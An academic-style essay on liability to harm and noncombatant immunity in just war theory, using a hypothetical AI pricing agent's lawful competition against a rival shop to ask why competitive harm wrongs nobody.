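# Liability to harm, noncombatant immunity, and what permits harm to lawful rivals

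## Liability to harm and the immunity of noncombatants

Just war theory concerns when a country may go to war and what its soldiers may do while fighting. One of its oldest rules, noncombatant immunity, forbids intentional attacks on people who take no part in the fighting. Over the past three decades, philosophers known as revisionists have tried to rebuild the theory on the rights that individuals have in ordinary life. Jeff McMahan, the most prominent of them, holds that a person normally becomes a legitimate target only by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. On his view, noncombatants are usually immune because they have done nothing to lose their rights.

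That idea is awkward outside war. People in business and in court harm their rivals every day. Most of those rivals have done nothing to lose their rights either, yet hardly anyone thinks the winners do wrong.

In a hypothetical case, shops A and B sell the same goods in the same town. The owner of A hands pricing and advertising over to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, and tells it to raise profits. The owner is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The agent cuts prices, buys adverts where B's customers will see them, and stays within the law. In a year A gains $60,000, customers save $20,000, and B loses $70,000 and closes. B's owner has suffered a competitive harm, which is a loss caused by a rival winning the customers. Most people would call this harm permissible, but it is hard to explain why.

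### Rights, and how a person comes to lack one

To harm someone, as the term is used here, is to leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Whether the harm also wrongs her depends on her rights. The rights at issue are claims, which other people owe it to her to respect. The owner of B has a claim that nobody burn the shop down, so everyone else has a duty not to. A liberty is only the absence of a duty not to act. If the owner of A has no duty not to cut prices, that owner is at liberty to cut them. The same is true of the owner of B, and neither owner's liberty gives the other a duty to stand aside.

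Acting against a claim is sometimes justified. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, says that a person who has a moral justification for doing so infringes the right, while a person who has none violates it. Either way the right is still there. In other cases it is missing. The holder may have given it up by consent, as a patient does before an operation, or she may have lost it through her own conduct, which is forfeiture. A person is liable to a harm when, because of what she has done, she lacks the usual right against it, so that inflicting it does not wrong her. (Some writers stretch "liability" to any cost that a person has a duty to bear, such as a tax bill.)

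Liability also differs from desert. If someone deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make them suffer even when nobody has to. McMahan points out that liability gives no such reason. It bears on who may be harmed when someone has to be.

The clearest cases of liability to harm are murderous attacks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Attacker sets out to kill Victim out of jealousy of Victim's success, and Victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Victim may throw it without wronging Attacker, who has no standing to complain, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. These marks of liability are useful because we can look for them without first settling which theory of liability is true.

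They also distinguish liability from the other common way of justifying harm to an unwilling person, the lesser-evil justification. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Engineer can turn it onto a side-track, where it will kill one man, Workman. Many people think Engineer may turn it. Workman has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, but Engineer infringes that right to prevent something much worse. Because Workman keeps the right, a small net benefit is not enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the good achieved must substantially outweigh the harm done. Many people also think the victims of such choices are owed compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether Workman may fight back, for instance by destroying the switch and killing Engineer.

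The case of the two shops does not look much like the trolley case. The gains total $80,000 and the loss is $70,000, so the surplus is proportionally much smaller than when five lives are saved and one is lost. If the harm to B's owner is permissible, we would at least want to know whether liability explains it, and that requires an account of how people become liable.

### Walzer and the danger a soldier poses

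Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern statement of the traditional answer for war. Walzer separates whether a country was right to go to war from whether its soldiers fight by the rules, and he holds soldiers responsible only for how they fight. Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, calls the result the Equality Doctrine. Under this doctrine, soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill one another if they obey the rules, whichever side has the just cause.

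Walzer argues that people who bear arms lose their right not to be attacked "because they pose a danger to other people" (quoted in McMahan, *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, 2006). Civilians pose no such danger, so they keep the right. This fits an old sense of "innocent", which goes back to the Latin *nocentes*, those who do harm. The term in this sense includes civilians who cheered for the war and excludes conscripts who hate it.

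The view is practical in battle, because a soldier can usually see who is carrying a weapon and doesn't have to work out whose cause is just. It is harder to defend as an account of how people lose rights outside war. Suppose that a malicious stranger attacks you and you defend yourself. You are now dangerous to him. If being dangerous were enough, you would have lost your right against his next blow, and McMahan thinks you plainly have not. Walzer himself accepts this reasoning for crime. A bank robber who shoots the guard cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank.

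Walzer defends treating soldiers differently partly on the grounds that they are young, know little about the reasons for the war, and are trained to obey. Lang, who is otherwise sympathetic to Walzer, grants that none of this justifies what they do. Ignorance and pressure may excuse a soldier who fights for an unjust cause, making it wrong to blame him, but they do not give him a right to kill people who are only defending their country. Those defenders are innocent in the relevant sense, because they have done nothing to lose their rights.

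### McMahan's responsibility account

Walzer bases liability on posing a danger, while McMahan bases it on responsibility for an unjust threat, which is a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm and has a right against it. Attacker poses an unjust threat to Victim, but Victim's grenade does not pose one to Attacker.

To be liable, a person must also be responsible for the threat. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, sets out what McMahan requires for this. The person must have some control over herself and be capable of rational choice, and she must have made voluntary choices that foreseeably contributed to the threat. She escapes responsibility only if she could not have known that her action risked contributing. She need not be blameworthy or pose the threat herself. Lazar imagines a gunsmith who lawfully sells a gun to a man without knowing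 that he plans to shoot the boss who sacked him. The gunsmith is blameless, but she bears a minimal share of responsibility for the threat because she chose to sell weapons and knows that buyers sometimes misuse them.

The argument from responsibility to liability rests on fairness. If one of two people must suffer harm, and only one of them brought the situation about by her choices, it is fairer that she bear it. She therefore loses her right not to suffer the harm needed to stop the threat. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, holds that when the harm cannot be divided and all else is equal, even slight responsibility is decisive if the other person has none.

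In a case known as Conscientious Driver, a woman who maintains her car well and always drives carefully loses control of it in a freak accident. The car will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows it up, which would kill the driver. McMahan concludes that the driver is liable to be killed. She is not culpable, but she chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people, while the pedestrian imposed no such risk on anyone.

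In the case called Mistake, a man's car breaks down at night near an isolated house. He is the identical twin of a notorious murderer who, unknown to him, has just escaped from prison. When he knocks to ask for a telephone, the frightened resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's belief is reasonable but false, and the threat to the twin is unjust. Because the resident is responsible for that threat, the twin may kill him in self-defence if he has no other way to survive.

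Liability requires agency. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff and he is about to land on you, the falling man has chosen nothing, and McMahan accepts the unpopular conclusion that he keeps his right not to be killed. The same goes for a caller who has no reason to suspect that a terrorist has rigged his telephone to set off a bomb when he next dials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this last verdict hard to reconcile with the one about the driver. A given call and a careful drive each have only a tiny chance of killing someone, and it is odd that a man's right to life should depend on the difference between those chances.

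The fairness argument is also open to doubt. Its defenders often describe the driver as a gambler who must bear the loss when the bet goes wrong. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, replies that a fair gamble requires players who understand what counts as losing, which is exactly what is in dispute. Lazar has objected that pedestrians also know that cars go out of control and choose to walk beside roads anyway. If both parties took a small risk, tossing a coin would be just as good a way to decide who suffers the harm.

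These objections are strongest when a blameless person loses her life despite bearing only minimal responsibility. They do not affect McMahan's verdict on Attacker. Rival accounts, which base liability on blame, causation alone or disrespect for others' rights, reach the same verdict.

### How much harm, and when

Liability to harm is always limited. Suppose Angela is about to slap Victoria over some spilt tomato juice, and Victoria's only defence is a flamethrower. Angela is threatening to wrong Victoria, and is perhaps liable to a shove, but not to being burned, so Victoria must put up with the slap.

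Narrow proportionality caps the harm that a liable person may suffer by reference to the threat for which she is liable. Harm to anyone who is not liable must pass a far stricter test, wide proportionality. If Victor stops an attack by Andy with a grenade that also injures a passer-by, Billy, the harm to Andy must be narrowly proportionate. The harm to Billy must be widely proportionate, because Billy keeps all his rights and only a lesser-evil justification could permit harming him. One may kill several murderous attackers to save one victim, but may not kill several bystanders to do so.

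McMahan adds that the cap is higher the more responsible the person is. Lazar illustrates this with a thief who is reaching for a precious vase. Its owner can break a bottle over the thief's head, which is certain to stop him without hurting her. She can tackle him, which is also certain to work and harms him less, but leaves her bruised. Or she can kick his shins, which harms him even less but may fail. She may use the bottle if the thief is fully culpable, but if he is responsible but blameless, for example because he reasonably believes that the vase is his own, she should kick his shins or accept the bruise and tackle him.

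The other limit is necessity. A defender must not inflict more harm than it takes to avert the threat with the means she actually has. If a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff and the victim could escape by parachute, shooting the gunman is unnecessary. McMahan makes necessity a condition of liability, so on his view the gunman is not liable to be shot. Helen Frowe, another leading writer on defensive killing, thinks the gunman is liable as long as the shot would stop him and is proportionate. But both hold that a person is not liable to defensive harm that could do nothing against the threat, such as killing a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose.

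### What protects civilians

Noncombatant immunity follows from these points without any special rule for war. Everyone starts with a right against attack, and unless they consent, only their own conduct can remove it. A child in the enemy's capital, a hospital patient, and a baker who only does his ordinary work have done nothing to lose that right. Attacking them would violate it, whatever their government has done.

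The protection McMahan offers differs in kind from Walzer's because it attaches to individuals. He insists that liability depends on what a person does, never on membership of a group, and that to think otherwise is to reason like a terrorist who holds people liable for their nationality. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion therefore have as strong a right to life as any civilian. Civilian immunity becomes a generalisation that can have exceptions. A civilian who bore heavy responsibility for starting an unjust war could in principle be a legitimate target if killing her would stop it. These are claims about what morality permits, and McMahan would keep the present laws of war, which treat both sides alike, because it is too hard to tell just soldiers from unjust ones on the battlefield.

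### Lazar's dilemma

The number of exceptions depends on how much responsibility a person must bear to be liable to lethal force. Lazar argues that no threshold gives the results McMahan wants, and calls this the responsibility dilemma.

If the threshold of responsibility is high, many soldiers on the unjust side fall below it. Many contribute little to the war. Lazar cites the much-criticised research of S. L. A. Marshall, an American general, who claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of the Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and carries between sixty and eighty aircraft, so most of those aboard never attack anyone directly. Other soldiers have good excuses. Their governments feed them propaganda and classify the facts, and in both Gulf Wars Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty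 for desertion. Soldiers on the just side cannot tell which of the people shooting at them are responsible enough, so if they may kill only those who are, they cannot fight at all. Lazar calls this view contingent pacifism, which holds that a just war is possible in theory but never in practice.

If the threshold were instead low enough to make nearly every soldier liable, civilians would be liable too. They vote, pay the taxes that buy the weapons, and raise and encourage the people who fight. A mathematics teacher may have taught a gunner the skills he needs. These contributions are small and individually unnecessary, but so are those of many soldiers, and most adults could foresee them. Only young children and a few others would remain immune, and the just side could wage something close to total war.

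In Lazar's example, Country B, the victim of aggression, can win a conventional war but would lose 20,000 lives on its own side. It can also win with no losses of its own by striking the aggressor's economic and political centres, which would kill 90,000 civilians, 72,000 of them adults and 18,000 children. If the adults are liable, their deaths do not count against the strikes. The comparison is then between 18,000 innocent deaths and 20,000, which favours the strikes. Lazar's point is that almost everyone will find this conclusion monstrous.

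He also accuses McMahan of hiding the problem with a double standard. McMahan treats slight responsibility as enough for liability when he discusses soldiers, because so much is at stake, but requires a high degree of it from civilians, although the stakes are the same.

### Small contributions

McMahan answers that what soldiers do differs greatly from what civilians do. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is ready to kill and may well have occasion to. Even a soldier who never fires raises the risk to innocent people, while an individual civilian hardly affects it. One vote almost never changes an election, and many people vote when no war is in prospect. Taxes are compulsory and mostly pay for things other than war, and people are justified in paying them. If helping a country's economy made people liable, its foreign trading partners would be liable too. McMahan compares the difference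 to that between ordinary drivers, who put everyone at slight risk, and a driver who is looking for you and means to run you over.

The size of the contribution also bears on necessity. A civilian usually contributes so little to the war that killing her does little to weaken the war effort. Such killings generally help the just side only by terrorising the survivors into surrender. McMahan suspects that liability to being used in that way requires real culpability, well beyond minimal responsibility. Lazar's 72,000 adults may therefore not be liable to the strikes, at least if the strikes work by spreading fear. If they work by cutting off supplies, this part of the reply is weaker, and McMahan has to argue that the sheer number of slightly responsible people can make killing them disproportionate.

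McMahan accepts that some soldiers will be harmless. He thinks that if about 95 percent of an army were liable, soldiers on the other side could reasonably treat any given member as a target, and the deaths of those who were not liable would be comparable to those of bystanders near a military objective.

Other philosophers defend civilians in similar ways. *Causal Contribution in War*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, counts Cécile Fabre among those who hold that most civilian contributions to war are too small or too remote to make anyone liable to attack.

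Frowe objects that making only a small contribution to a threat does not seem to protect people from liability in other settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case called Bathtub. Bad Guy wants to drown Victim and offers $20 to anyone who will help. While he holds Victim down, 110 helpers each pour one litre of water into the bath, and 100 litres are enough to kill. Each helper adds less than a hundredth of the water, and any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the outcome. Yet it seems that Victim may kill a helper if that is the only way to escape.

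I would not be easy to explain that away by measuring the water more carefully.

The helpers differ from most taxpayers in other ways. They know that they are helping to drown someone, they do it for money, nobody compels them, and killing one of them would save Victim. Bathtub is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a small contribution is enough for immunity. It is a weaker objection to McMahan's fuller position, which also considers foresight, excuses and the good that the harm would do. But under that position, no clear rule protects civilians. A munitions worker who understands and supports an unjust war may be uncomfortably similar to the helpers.

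Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, observes that the defence of civilians assumes that one person can be more of a cause than another, which she doubts. Christie would drop the causal requirement and base liability on responsibility for making the effort, because the requirement exempts soldiers who try to fight for an unjust cause but fail through incompetence or faulty equipment. His view would ease the pacifist side of Lazar's dilemma, but it would not by itself protect civilians who make an effort of their own.

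### A test for individuals

Lazar and McMahan disagree about whether the responsibility account can produce a tolerable ethics of war. The account's starting point is separate from that dispute, and it is the part that applies to the two shops. According to McMahan, war does not suspend the rights people have in ordinary life, and whatever justifies killing in war must also be able to justify it outside war. The argument therefore relies on cases from civilian life, involving a driver, a frightened resident, a vase and a bathtub.

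The account also covers harms other than killing. McMahan concentrates on killing for simplicity but says that much of his argument extends to other harms, and the thief in Lazar's example threatens only property. The test therefore applies to anyone who stands to be harmed by another person, including the owner of shop B, who is about to lose $70,000. A person meets it if she is responsible for an unjust threat and the harm would be a necessary and proportionate way of averting that threat.

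## Why a lawful rival is not liable

The owner of B meets some of these conditions. Her shop takes customers who would otherwise go to A, so she threatens A with harm in the ordinary sense. She also chose to open the shop and could easily foresee that A would lose sales. She is therefore more clearly responsible for that harm than the careful driver is for her skidding car, since the driver ran only a tiny risk of hurting anyone.

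Under this test, B's owner is not liable to any defensive harm, because she poses no unjust threat. A threat is unjust only if its victim has a right against the harm. A's owner has a right that nobody smash the shop's windows or spread lies about its goods, but B's owner does neither. A's owner may hope that people will keep shopping there, but she has no right that they do, so a customer who walks past A to reach B takes nothing that belongs to her.

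McMahan defines "unjust" in two ways in his 2005 paper. He first calls a threat unjust if the harm would wrong the victim, and later calls a harm unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. The two definitions give the same results for killing, which was his subject, because everyone has a right not to be killed unless they have lost it or given it up. They give different results in trade. A's owner is not liable to lose customers and never agreed to lose them, so the later definition, taken literally, implies that B threatens A unjustly by opening for business. McMahan can hardly have meant that, and only the earlier definition is usable for trade.

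Even the literal wording would not justify what A did. Liability covers only the harm needed to avert a threat, and A's agent was following instructions to raise profits, not defending A's existing trade. A ended the year $60,000 better off. At most, B's owner would have been liable to the harm needed to keep A from ending up worse off.

### The other accounts

Other theories of liability disagree with McMahan about many cases, but the culpability account, which is stricter than his, also implies that B's owner is not liable. Ferzan, in *Culpable Aggression* (2012), argues that an aggressor becomes liable by forming an intention to kill purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, with no justification or excuse, or by knowingly making the defender believe that he has such an intention. The careful driver does neither, and B's owner is even further from doing so. As McMahan points out in a reply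 to Ferzan, her view also implies that force against people who are not culpable is unjustified, even if the defender has an excuse. If A's price cut counted as defensive force, A's owner could therefore hope for an excuse at best.

Suppose B's owner keeps her prices low out of spite, because she wants A to go under. We might think less of her, but she would still not be liable. Liability on this account requires culpability for an unjust threat, and selling cheaply out of spite does not create one.

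The causal account, which the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, is the most permissive. Thomson thinks you may kill the falling man whom McMahan would spare, because he will violate your right not to be killed if he lands on you, even though he has chosen nothing. An account that makes even him liable might also seem to make a shopkeeper liable for competing on purpose.

The case of the falling man doesn't show that a lawful rival is liable, because the falling man is about to violate a right, and causing harm is not enough for that. In *Causality and Rights*, Thomson (1987) describes a man who throws a brick, on a whim, at someone waiting for a bus. The brick hits a passer-by on his way to the stop and bounces off him into the waiting man, who loses an eye. Thomson argues that the passer-by's walk was one of the causes of the injury, although he plainly infringed nobody's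 right. She says she cannot give a complete list of the ways in which people cause harm without infringing rights. Competition seems to be one of them, but her example doesn't explain why, since the passer-by had no idea what his walk would lead to, whereas B's owner knows that she is costing A money.

B's owner stands between A and an extra $60,000, but A has no claim to that money. A person trapped in a burning building, by contrast, has a strong claim to get out. B's case therefore does not depend on the dispute over whether you may harm someone who innocently blocks your only exit from a fire. Thomson denies that you may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frowe's objection that someone who blocked the exit out of malice would surely be liable, and that if a person can violate rights without exercising any agency, the innocent obstructor should be liable too.

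On Jonathan Quong's moral status account, a person is liable if she is responsible for a threat and treats the victim as lacking a right that he actually has. The frightened resident treats the twin as having lost his right to life. The twin has not lost it, so the resident is liable. The careful driver makes no such mistake, according to Quong, because the benefits of a practice like driving help to determine what rights people have. B's owner treats A as having no right to its customers, and if A has no such right, she makes no mistake either. David Clark objects that Quong's account is too narrow, because a person who wrongly believes that her action endangers nobody can also be liable. Widening the account to include such people would not make B's owner liable, because she knows that she is harming A.

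These accounts disagree about the driver and the falling man but agree about the shopkeeper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they all assume that a person becomes liable only by threatening to transgress someone's rights. (Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich reject that assumption, but they still require the person to act impermissibly, and B's owner does not.) The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Every account assumes, without explanation, that A has no right to its customers.

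### Three claims

A and B are in the same position here, so if A's owner has no right to keep her customers, neither does B's, and the $70,000 loss infringes no right. That would settle the matter, but it is a large assumption that the owners have no such right.

In *Libertarianism, Utility and Economic Competition*, Wolff imagines a man whose copying business employs scribes. Someone with more money sets up a printing press, and the copying business collapses. The owner is ruined as surely as if a rival had burned down his premises or an employee had stolen the year's takings. Under capitalism he has rights against arson and theft but none against competition from the printing press. Wolff thinks this difference badly needs explaining.

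The puzzle can be stated as three claims about the two shops:

1. B's owner has a right against the loss.
2. She has not lost that right or given it up, and nothing overrides it.
3. A may inflict the loss.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. If B's owner has the right and nothing overrides it, then A violates it by taking her customers, so A may not take them.

Wolff's comparison is the main reason to believe that she has a right against the loss. It would be odd if she had a strong right against losing $70,000 to arson but no right against losing it to a rival's prices. She does not meet the test for liability, so she has not forfeited the right. This supports only part of the claim that she still has it, because she might have given it up by consent. Even if she still has it, something might override it.

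The claim that A is permitted to cause the harm would be hard to give up. Gordon (1984), in *Note on Singer's The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence*, describes economic life as the area where legal privileges to harm others are most obvious. Lawyers call such harm *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal injury. The law might be mistaken about morality, but anyone who thinks so has to say that almost every successful business wrongs somebody.

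Liability doesn't seem to solve the puzzle even if we suppose that B's owner has a right not to lose customers to A. A's owner must then have the same right against B, so each threatens to infringe the other's right simply by opening. But a threat is unjust only if its victim is not liable to the harm. A's price cut therefore threatens B's owner unjustly, and makes A's owner liable, if and only if B's owner is not liable herself. Exactly one of them must be liable, but if both shops have traded in the same town for years, we have no basis for saying which. McMahan's usual tie-breaker is that the more responsible party should bear the harm, and that would probably be A's owner, since A started cutting prices.

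### Lesser evils and self-interest

If liability can't explain A's permission, perhaps something overrides B's right. McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* gives an example of a lesser-evil justification in which a bomber crew can save 100 civilians by destroying a military target, but the debris will kill five people in a village across the border. The crew would save twenty people for each person killed, compared with five in the trolley case.

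For the two shops, the ratio of gains to losses is eight to seven, with a net benefit of only $10,000. Even this overstates the case for A, because the $80,000 that A and the customers gained is a benefit produced rather than a harm averted. A also keeps $60,000 of that money, and without it, other people have gained $20,000 against a $70,000 loss.

The justification would also require A to compensate B's owner, and hardly anyone thinks A owes that. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) describes an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. He is justified in doing so, but he owes the owner for the broken window and the medical supplies. If A's case were like this, A would owe B's owner $70,000. Since A made only $60,000, it would end the year $10,000 worse off than if it had left its prices alone.

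A's permission to compete also isn't a lesser-evil justification. McMahan distinguishes a merely permissible act, which isn't wrong, from a justified one, which there is also a positive moral reason to do. Frowe argues further that people with a lesser-evil justification for saving others are typically required to act on it, so Engineer must turn the trolley. If the same were true of trade, A would have a duty to put B out of business whenever customers would save enough. But A's owner seems to need no moral reason to cut prices, and would do nothing wrong by leaving them as they were.

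Competition as a whole may do far more good than this one price cut. That would be a reason for having the practice, but it would take a further argument to show why B's owner in particular must put up with her loss.

Another justification, which does not depend on the overall balance of good and harm, is that people may give their own interests more weight than those of strangers. Many philosophers accept this permission, known as an agent-relative prerogative. They first used it to explain why nobody has to make huge sacrifices to help others. Critics objected that if my interests count for more when I refuse to help, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also count for more when I do harm. Quong and several others accept this implication. They say that you may kill the falling man to save yourself even though he is not liable, and that he may fight back because he has a prerogative too.

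The prerogative suits competition better than liability does. A's owner may favour A and B's owner may favour B, and neither has to think the other has lost any rights. But the prerogative's limits are hard to set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why it would not permit a starving person to eat a baby.

The same problem arises with the shops. For a gain of $60,000 to outweigh a loss of $70,000, A's owner needs to count A's interests only about 1.17 times as heavily as B's. If, instead of cutting prices, A's owner hired someone to empty B's stockroom at night, taking goods worth $70,000 to B and selling them for $60,000, the gain and the loss would be the same. So if the prerogative permits the price cut, it is hard to see why it doesn't permit the burglary.

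The obvious reply, that B's owner has a right to her stock but not to her customers, implies that she has no right against the loss and that A never needed a prerogative to cut prices. A defender of the prerogative could say instead that B's owner has both rights and that the one to her stock is much stronger, but would then have to explain why, which is Wolff's question again. Quong and Lazar have proposed principles that limit whom a person may harm under a prerogative, but they designed them mostly for people trying to save their lives, whereas A's owner only wanted a better year for the business.

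### Liability without forfeiture

So far liability has meant the loss of a right through one's own conduct, but Tadros argues in *Duty and Liability* that this is too narrow. From 2010, people in Britain who earned more than £150,000 a year faced a 50 percent rate of income tax. If that tax was just, they were liable to pay it, even if their high income came as a surprise, and they had not forfeited anything by earning it. Tadros also imagines a just system of conscription that selects people between 18 and 40 at random. Everyone in that age range is liable to conscription, although they did not forfeit a right by turning 18.

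Tadros proposes that a person is liable to a harm if inflicting it infringes no right of hers, whether she lost the right or never had it. The most important way to lack the right is to have an enforceable duty to bear the harm. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and you could rescue her, but you would lose a finger. Tadros assumes that you must give up the finger, though you would not have to give up a foot. If you refuse, he thinks, someone else may throw you in so that the child can climb to safety. He says the same if you are unconscious and have refused nothing, because he thinks the duty makes you liable whether or not you have misbehaved. He distinguishes liability from consent. A boxer who agrees to take punches is not liable to them, because it is his consent that makes them permissible.

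In this broad sense, B's owner might be liable after all, if she has a duty to bear the $70,000 loss for the sake of A and its customers. This would be a strange duty, because she would lose her livelihood for a rival's profit and some savings for customers, whereas the pond case weighs a finger against a child's life. People with a duty to bear a loss are also not supposed to avoid it, but B's owner may do everything lawful to keep her customers.

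Conscription suggests a more plausible version. A young man has no duty to serve until the lottery selects him. Similarly, B's owner might have no duty to lose, but a duty to accept the result if she does. She may not, for example, take the lost $70,000 from A's till. But Tadros makes the conscript's duty depend on whether the draft is just. The owner's duty would likewise depend on whatever makes competition just, which is what we are trying to find out.

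The other option is to say that she never had a right against the loss. She then counts as liable on Tadros's definition, but only because "liable" now means that she has no such right. The definition gives us no reason to believe that she lacks it. Steinhoff (2016), in *The Liability of Justified Attackers*, criticises a similar move in the debate about self-defence. He says that a proper argument might show that a right has certain limits, but nobody can establish them by stipulating whatever limits suit their view. Wolff makes much the same complaint about libertarians who simply include a freedom to compete in their list of basic rights.

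Calling the rival liable in the broad sense therefore mostly restates the question. Tadros's examples still show that a person can lack a right against a serious harm without having done anything to forfeit it, so explaining A's permission doesn't require finding fault with B's owner.

### Fighting back

Neither Attacker nor B's owner can complain of being wronged or claim compensation, which may be why it seems natural to call both liable. But they differ in what they may do about the harm and in what other people may do to them.

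Attacker may not fight back. McMahan treats this as part of the logic of liability, since a person who has no right against a harm has no right to defend himself against it. He allows rare exceptions, as when a police sniper is about to shoot a terrorist who is about to commit a murder. The terrorist has resolved to disarm a bomb that night, and hundreds will die if he doesn't live to do it. The terrorist may be justified in killing the sniper, but only to save those hundreds. B's owner needs no such reason to fight back. She may match A's prices, improve her service or hire an AI agent of her own.

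Third parties may also help either competitor in trade. A bank, for example, may lend to A, to B or to both. By contrast, Ferzan notes that third parties may help only the defender against a culpable aggressor.

The limits on harm also differ. Victim may do to Attacker only what is necessary and proportionate. A's owner doesn't have to look for the price cut that hurts B least, and may cut prices for a small gain even if B's owner loses her whole business as a result. Yet Victim may throw a grenade at Attacker, while A's owner may not break even one of B's windows, although that would cost B far less than the price cut did. This is because B's owner keeps every right she had against force and fraud.

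The ethics of killing offers one fairly close parallel to a contest in which both sides may fight. In 2005 McMahan thought that civilians in the path of a justified bombing raid were allowed to shoot down the bomber, and that its pilot was allowed to kill them first to stop them, although neither side was liable. By 2014 he had come to think that the civilians probably may not shoot. Even on his earlier view, each side infringed the other's rights and disinterested outsiders had to stay neutral, whereas people don't think either is true of competing shops.

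Steinhoff's distinction between a claim to defend oneself and a liberty to do so fits the shops better. If Victim has a claim to defend himself, Attacker wrongs him by resisting, and two people cannot both have that claim against each other. The owners of A and B seem instead to have liberties, which two people can both hold, so each may try to win the customers without wronging the other.

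## The view that losing to a rival violates no right

The simplest solution to the puzzle about the two shops is to reject the first of its three claims. If B's owner never had a right against losing customers to A, nobody needs to explain how she lost that right or what overrides it. This is probably the most common view. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, observes that writers often cite lost profits and customers to show that a person can be harmed without being wronged.

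John Stuart Mill defends a version of this view in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that only harm to others can justify society in restraining someone, but that such harm is not always enough. Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, he points out, gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Yet the disappointed competitors have no right, "either legal or moral", to be spared this kind of suffering. Mill thinks society should step in only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery.

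Mill's reason is that mankind does better overall if people pursue their aims without worrying about losses of this kind. He rules out force and fraud on the same ground, because permitting them is against the general interest. So he infers from the benefits of competition that the losers have no right against such losses. If competition in some trade did more harm than good, his argument would give no reason to deny them that right. Later philosophers have tried to reach his conclusion without adding up benefits.

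### What a rival leaves alone

Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that liberals should replace Mill's concern with harm by a "sovereignty principle", which protects each person's independence in her own affairs. On this view, an act can wrong someone without harming him. In one of Ripstein's examples, a dentist secretly puts fluoride on the teeth of a patient who campaigns against it. The treatment may do the patient good, but it wrongs him, because what happens to his teeth is for him to decide. An act can also harm people without wronging them, as when someone builds a better mousetrap and a rival loses customers, or a hotel closes and the restaurant next door suffers. The rival and the restaurant owner are worse off, but nobody has taken over anything that was theirs to control.

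Ripstein sets out the theory behind these examples in *Force and Freedom* (2009), a study of Kant's political philosophy. Wright (2022) explains in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"* that Ripstein understands freedom as the capacity to choose the ends for which you will use your own means, chiefly your body and your property. On this view, other people can interfere with this capacity only by damaging or restraining your means, or by using them for purposes you have not chosen. Anything else they do merely changes the "context" in which you act. Ripstein's examples include buying the last quart of milk in the shop, marketing a product that competes with yours, and taking down a fence on my land that happened to shelter yours from the wind.

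After A's price cut, B's owner still has her premises and her stock, and still decides what to do with them, but fewer people want to buy from her. An arsonist would have destroyed something she owned, and a thief would have taken it. This gives Ripstein an answer to Wolff's question about why the law protects a copying business from fire but not from the printing press. Ripstein accepts the implication that a fair contest wrongs nobody, however badly the loser does.

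The view looks stronger still because a right to keep one's trade would require B's customers to go on buying from B, or A to keep its prices up. Either way, B's owner would have a say over money and goods that belong to somebody else. Ripstein makes a similar point about the law of private wrongs. According to a review of his later book *Private Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people have no legal claim over conduct that neither uses nor damages what is theirs, because such a claim would interfere with other people's right to use their own means for their own purposes.

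Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, starts from the idea that each person is responsible for her own life. In a passage of *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that Cornell quotes, he compares people to swimmers in separate lanes. One person gets the blue ribbon, the job or the house on the hill that another wanted, but each may concentrate on his own race. Dworkin calls what the loser suffers "bare competition harm" and contrasts it with "deliberate harm". He says nobody could even begin to lead a life if bare competition harm were banned. Taking a job or buying a house would require permission from everyone else who wanted it.

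The word "deliberate" is a little misleading here, because A's agent also drew B's customers away on purpose, by placing adverts where they would see them. Dworkin explains the contrast by who gets to make a decision. When a supermarket chain picks the town where a man has a small grocery, the grocer suffers because he is in the wrong place at the wrong time. He would suffer the other kind of harm if somebody usurped a decision that was his to make, such as what to do with his body. Dworkin and Ripstein agree on this point.

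Dworkin's argument works well against a general ban on competitive harm, but less well against more modest rights. If a rule entitled ruined shopkeepers to a year's notice, or to a share of the winner's gains, success would become more expensive, but people could still lead their lives. Ripstein's argument also applies to these modest rules, because they would burden A's use of its own goods for the sake of trade that B's owner never owned.

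### Loss without legal injury

English judges took a similar position long before the philosophers did. Noah's *Unfair Competition* (1952) describes the Gloucester schoolmasters' case of 1410, in which two established schoolmasters sued a third who had set up a competing school, charged lower fees and attracted pupils who would have gone to them. The court rejected their claim. One judge, in a remark that anticipates Mill, called the newcomer's conduct "a virtuous and charitable thing, and an ease to the people". Another, whose view is closer to Ripstein's, said that it would be against reason to stop a master from keeping a school where he pleased.

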